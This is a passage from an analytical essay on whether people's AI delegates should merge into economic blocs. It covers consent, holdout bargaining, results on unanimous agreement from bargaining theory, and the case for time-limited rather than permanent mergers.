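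A stronger right, allowing any member to end the whole bloc, would work in case A. It resembles unilateral termination in Heitzig's model, which he compares with the Paris climate agreement, though when a country leaves that agreement, the others can carry on without it. If all 100 people in case A had signed a single agreement that any member could end, any of them could return everyone to 50, and nobody would need to fear signing. If the bloc had grown through separate agreements instead, cancelling the last one would leave the earlier ones in place. The right would also let any member in case B threaten to end the bloc unless the others paid her.

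Each new member costs each outsider $400 a year, and a duty to deal with outsiders would reduce that loss directly. If a law requiring the bloc to trade on reasonable terms cut the loss to $250, the tipping point in case A would rise from 40 members to 57. The law would have to cut the loss to about $100 to make refusing as good as joining even for the last holdout. Such a law would not come close to making refusal a real option in case B, where the last holdout would have about 40 outside the bloc and 79.5 inside.

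This duty costs the members something too. In the earlier example of the nursery and Carla, the merged agent would have to sell Ben the saplings and lose $50. A court would also have to recognise evasion, such as quoting Ben a price he can't pay or delivering the trees in June.

### Asking two questions

A person's signature shows only that she wants to be inside if the bloc forms. For takeovers, Bebchuk proposed asking shareholders separately whether they approve of the bid. A bloc could likewise ask each person whether she wants the merger and, separately, whether she wants to be in it if it happens.

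In case A, a merger would fail if it needed 60 approvals but could go through if it needed 60 signatures. The first question takes almost no effort to ask, and people have no reason to lie, because each person's answer affects only whether the bloc forms, not what she gets from it.

The bloc would have to ask the person herself, not her delegate. A delegate told to maximise her income might answer correctly in case A, but it may not know that she would give up $15,000 a year to keep it.

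Requiring majority approval still allows the majority to impose a loss on the rest. Suppose 70 people gain from a merger and 30 lose. The 70 would vote it through, and the 30 would then face the same choice as Ben. The second question can't help them, since it only offers membership of a bloc they didn't want. They also need the guarantee, but it creates a reason to lie.

### Refusing in order to be paid

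All these protections make refusing easier both for someone who dislikes the bloc and for someone who likes it but wants a better price. Under unanimity, the whole gain in case B depends on each signature. One person could refuse to sign unless the others paid her $2 million a year, and the others would each still be about $9,300 better off if they agreed. If a second person made the same demand, the merger would collapse.

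This isn't obviously abuse. Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough that a person isn't sorry afterwards, from market compensation, which is what she would have got by negotiating beforehand. A guarantee of 50 is full compensation. Someone who asks for part of the gain her consent makes possible wants market compensation, as any seller does. But 100 people can't each get most of the gain.

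Locke thought unanimity was hopeless because illness and business keep people away from meetings, and because their opinions and interests differ. A society that needed everyone's consent for everything would dissolve as soon as it formed, like Cato, who went into the theatre only to go out again. Locke therefore let the majority decide once people had united, unless they had agreed on a larger number. Software delegates could solve the problem of absence, since they don't fall ill, but the deeper obstacle is that opinions and interests would still differ.

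Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, studied group decisions that require everyone's agreement, when each person alone knows what agreeing is worth to her. They proved that if these values are independent, then under very mild conditions the probability that the group agrees to a worthwhile proposal goes to zero as the group grows. They also gave an example in which this happens even though everybody knows the proposal is worthwhile.

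Suppose a merger brings each person either a gain of 30 or a loss of 10, with equal chances, and nobody else can tell which. The merger happens if the claims add up to a gain, and those who claim a gain compensate those who claim a loss. With two people, each person does better by being honest. Someone who gains keeps 30 if the other person also gains, and 20 after paying 10 in compensation if the other person loses, so she expects 25. If she pretends to lose, she gets 40, including compensation, when the other person gains. But she gets nothing when the other person loses, because the merger then looks bad for both and doesn't happen, so she expects only 20.

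With 100 people, one person's false claim that she would lose from the merger has almost no chance of stopping it. If she gains 30 and tells the truth, she pays about 10 and keeps 20. If she pretends to lose, she collects 10 and has 40. So everyone who gains pretends to lose, and nobody is left to pay the compensation. The organisers could make honesty worthwhile only by giving everyone the same 10, whether they gain or lose, and then there would be nobody to collect it from.

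Lehrer and Neeman (2000), in *The Scope of Anonymous Voluntary Bargaining Under Asymmetric Information*, reach a similar result when people know something about their neighbours' wishes but little about those of strangers. They assume a procedure that depends on which answers people give, not who gives them. As the group grows, the outcome stops depending on what anybody wants. Either little changes, or the procedure becomes coercive and imposes losses on some people who would have vetoed it.

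Lehrer and Neeman's real-world example is oil fields, which often lie under land belonging to several owners. Nearly everyone agrees that running a field as a single unit is more efficient. Americans first struck oil in 1859, yet as late as 1975, up to 60 per cent of the fields in Oklahoma and 80 per cent of those in Texas were still not completely unified, according to research they cite.

AI delegates might weaken this result. Earlier theorists showed that if people's wishes are even slightly correlated, an organiser can get them to answer truthfully by making them bet on each other's answers. Lehrer and Neeman think this is impractical in a large group, because the organiser would have to know what each person believes about everyone else. An organiser who could question a million delegates might come closer to knowing this. But the same method lets the organiser keep whatever people could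 otherwise have gained from their private knowledge of their own wishes, so the merger would go ahead and leave most members barely better off than before.

The guarantee avoids part of the difficulty because people don't have to say what the merger is worth to them. Dana, who would give up $15,000 a year to keep her delegate, can join or stay out without explaining herself, and she can't block the others either way. The bloc needs to know only what refusers earned before, which is easier to check than what they feel. But the guarantee pays only for lost income, not for losses that never appear in anyone's accounts, such as having to deal with a single powerful agent.

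The guarantee does give the last holdout in case B a strong bargaining position. With 99 members, her joining would raise the others' combined income by $49,500 and save them the $39,600 they pay to top her up. She could therefore ask for as much as $89,100 a year on top of an ordinary member's income. Without the guarantee, she would have $10,400 and little time to negotiate. A rule that everyone joins on the same terms would stop this, because the bloc couldn't pay her extra. It would also protect latecomers from being offered worse terms. A holdout who really dislikes the bloc would lose nothing, because the rule only prevents bargaining for special treatment.

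### Which mistake costs more

Any set of terms will sometimes let through a merger like case A or block one like case B. Over a single year, blocking B is the worse mistake, since each person misses out on $29,500, compared with a loss of $10,100 if A goes through. But people who turn down a good merger can try again, while a merger of delegates may be permanent. If A lasts 30 years, each person loses $303,000, about as much as each would miss out on if the group took ten years to accept B.

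So if the two cases are equally likely and nobody can tell them apart, caution is right when people can reconsider within ten years. The oil fields show that people may not be able to, since many fields were still not fully unified more than a century after the first strike. Requiring strict unanimity could turn a delay into a permanent refusal, and then refusing would not be the reversible choice.

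The figures also leave out the worst that could happen. A bloc in case A pays its members a bit less every year, but a merged agent that misunderstood them could do far more damage, and nobody would be able to switch it off. Blocking B carries no such risk, because people go on living on $50,000 as they did before the merger was proposed. The terms should therefore be stricter for a merger that nobody can undo than for one that ends after a fixed time unless its members renew it.

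A merger with an end date would be the best way to find out which case applies. If the people in case A merged for a year and then voted not to renew, the trial would cost each of them $10,100, provided they could go back to 50. They could do so only if the members' assets had stayed separable and their old trading partners still existed. The packing house would have to stay open during the trial, even though the bloc might have no use for it, and someone would have to pay its staff. Unless the proposal provided for that, the members might have no way out at the end of the year.
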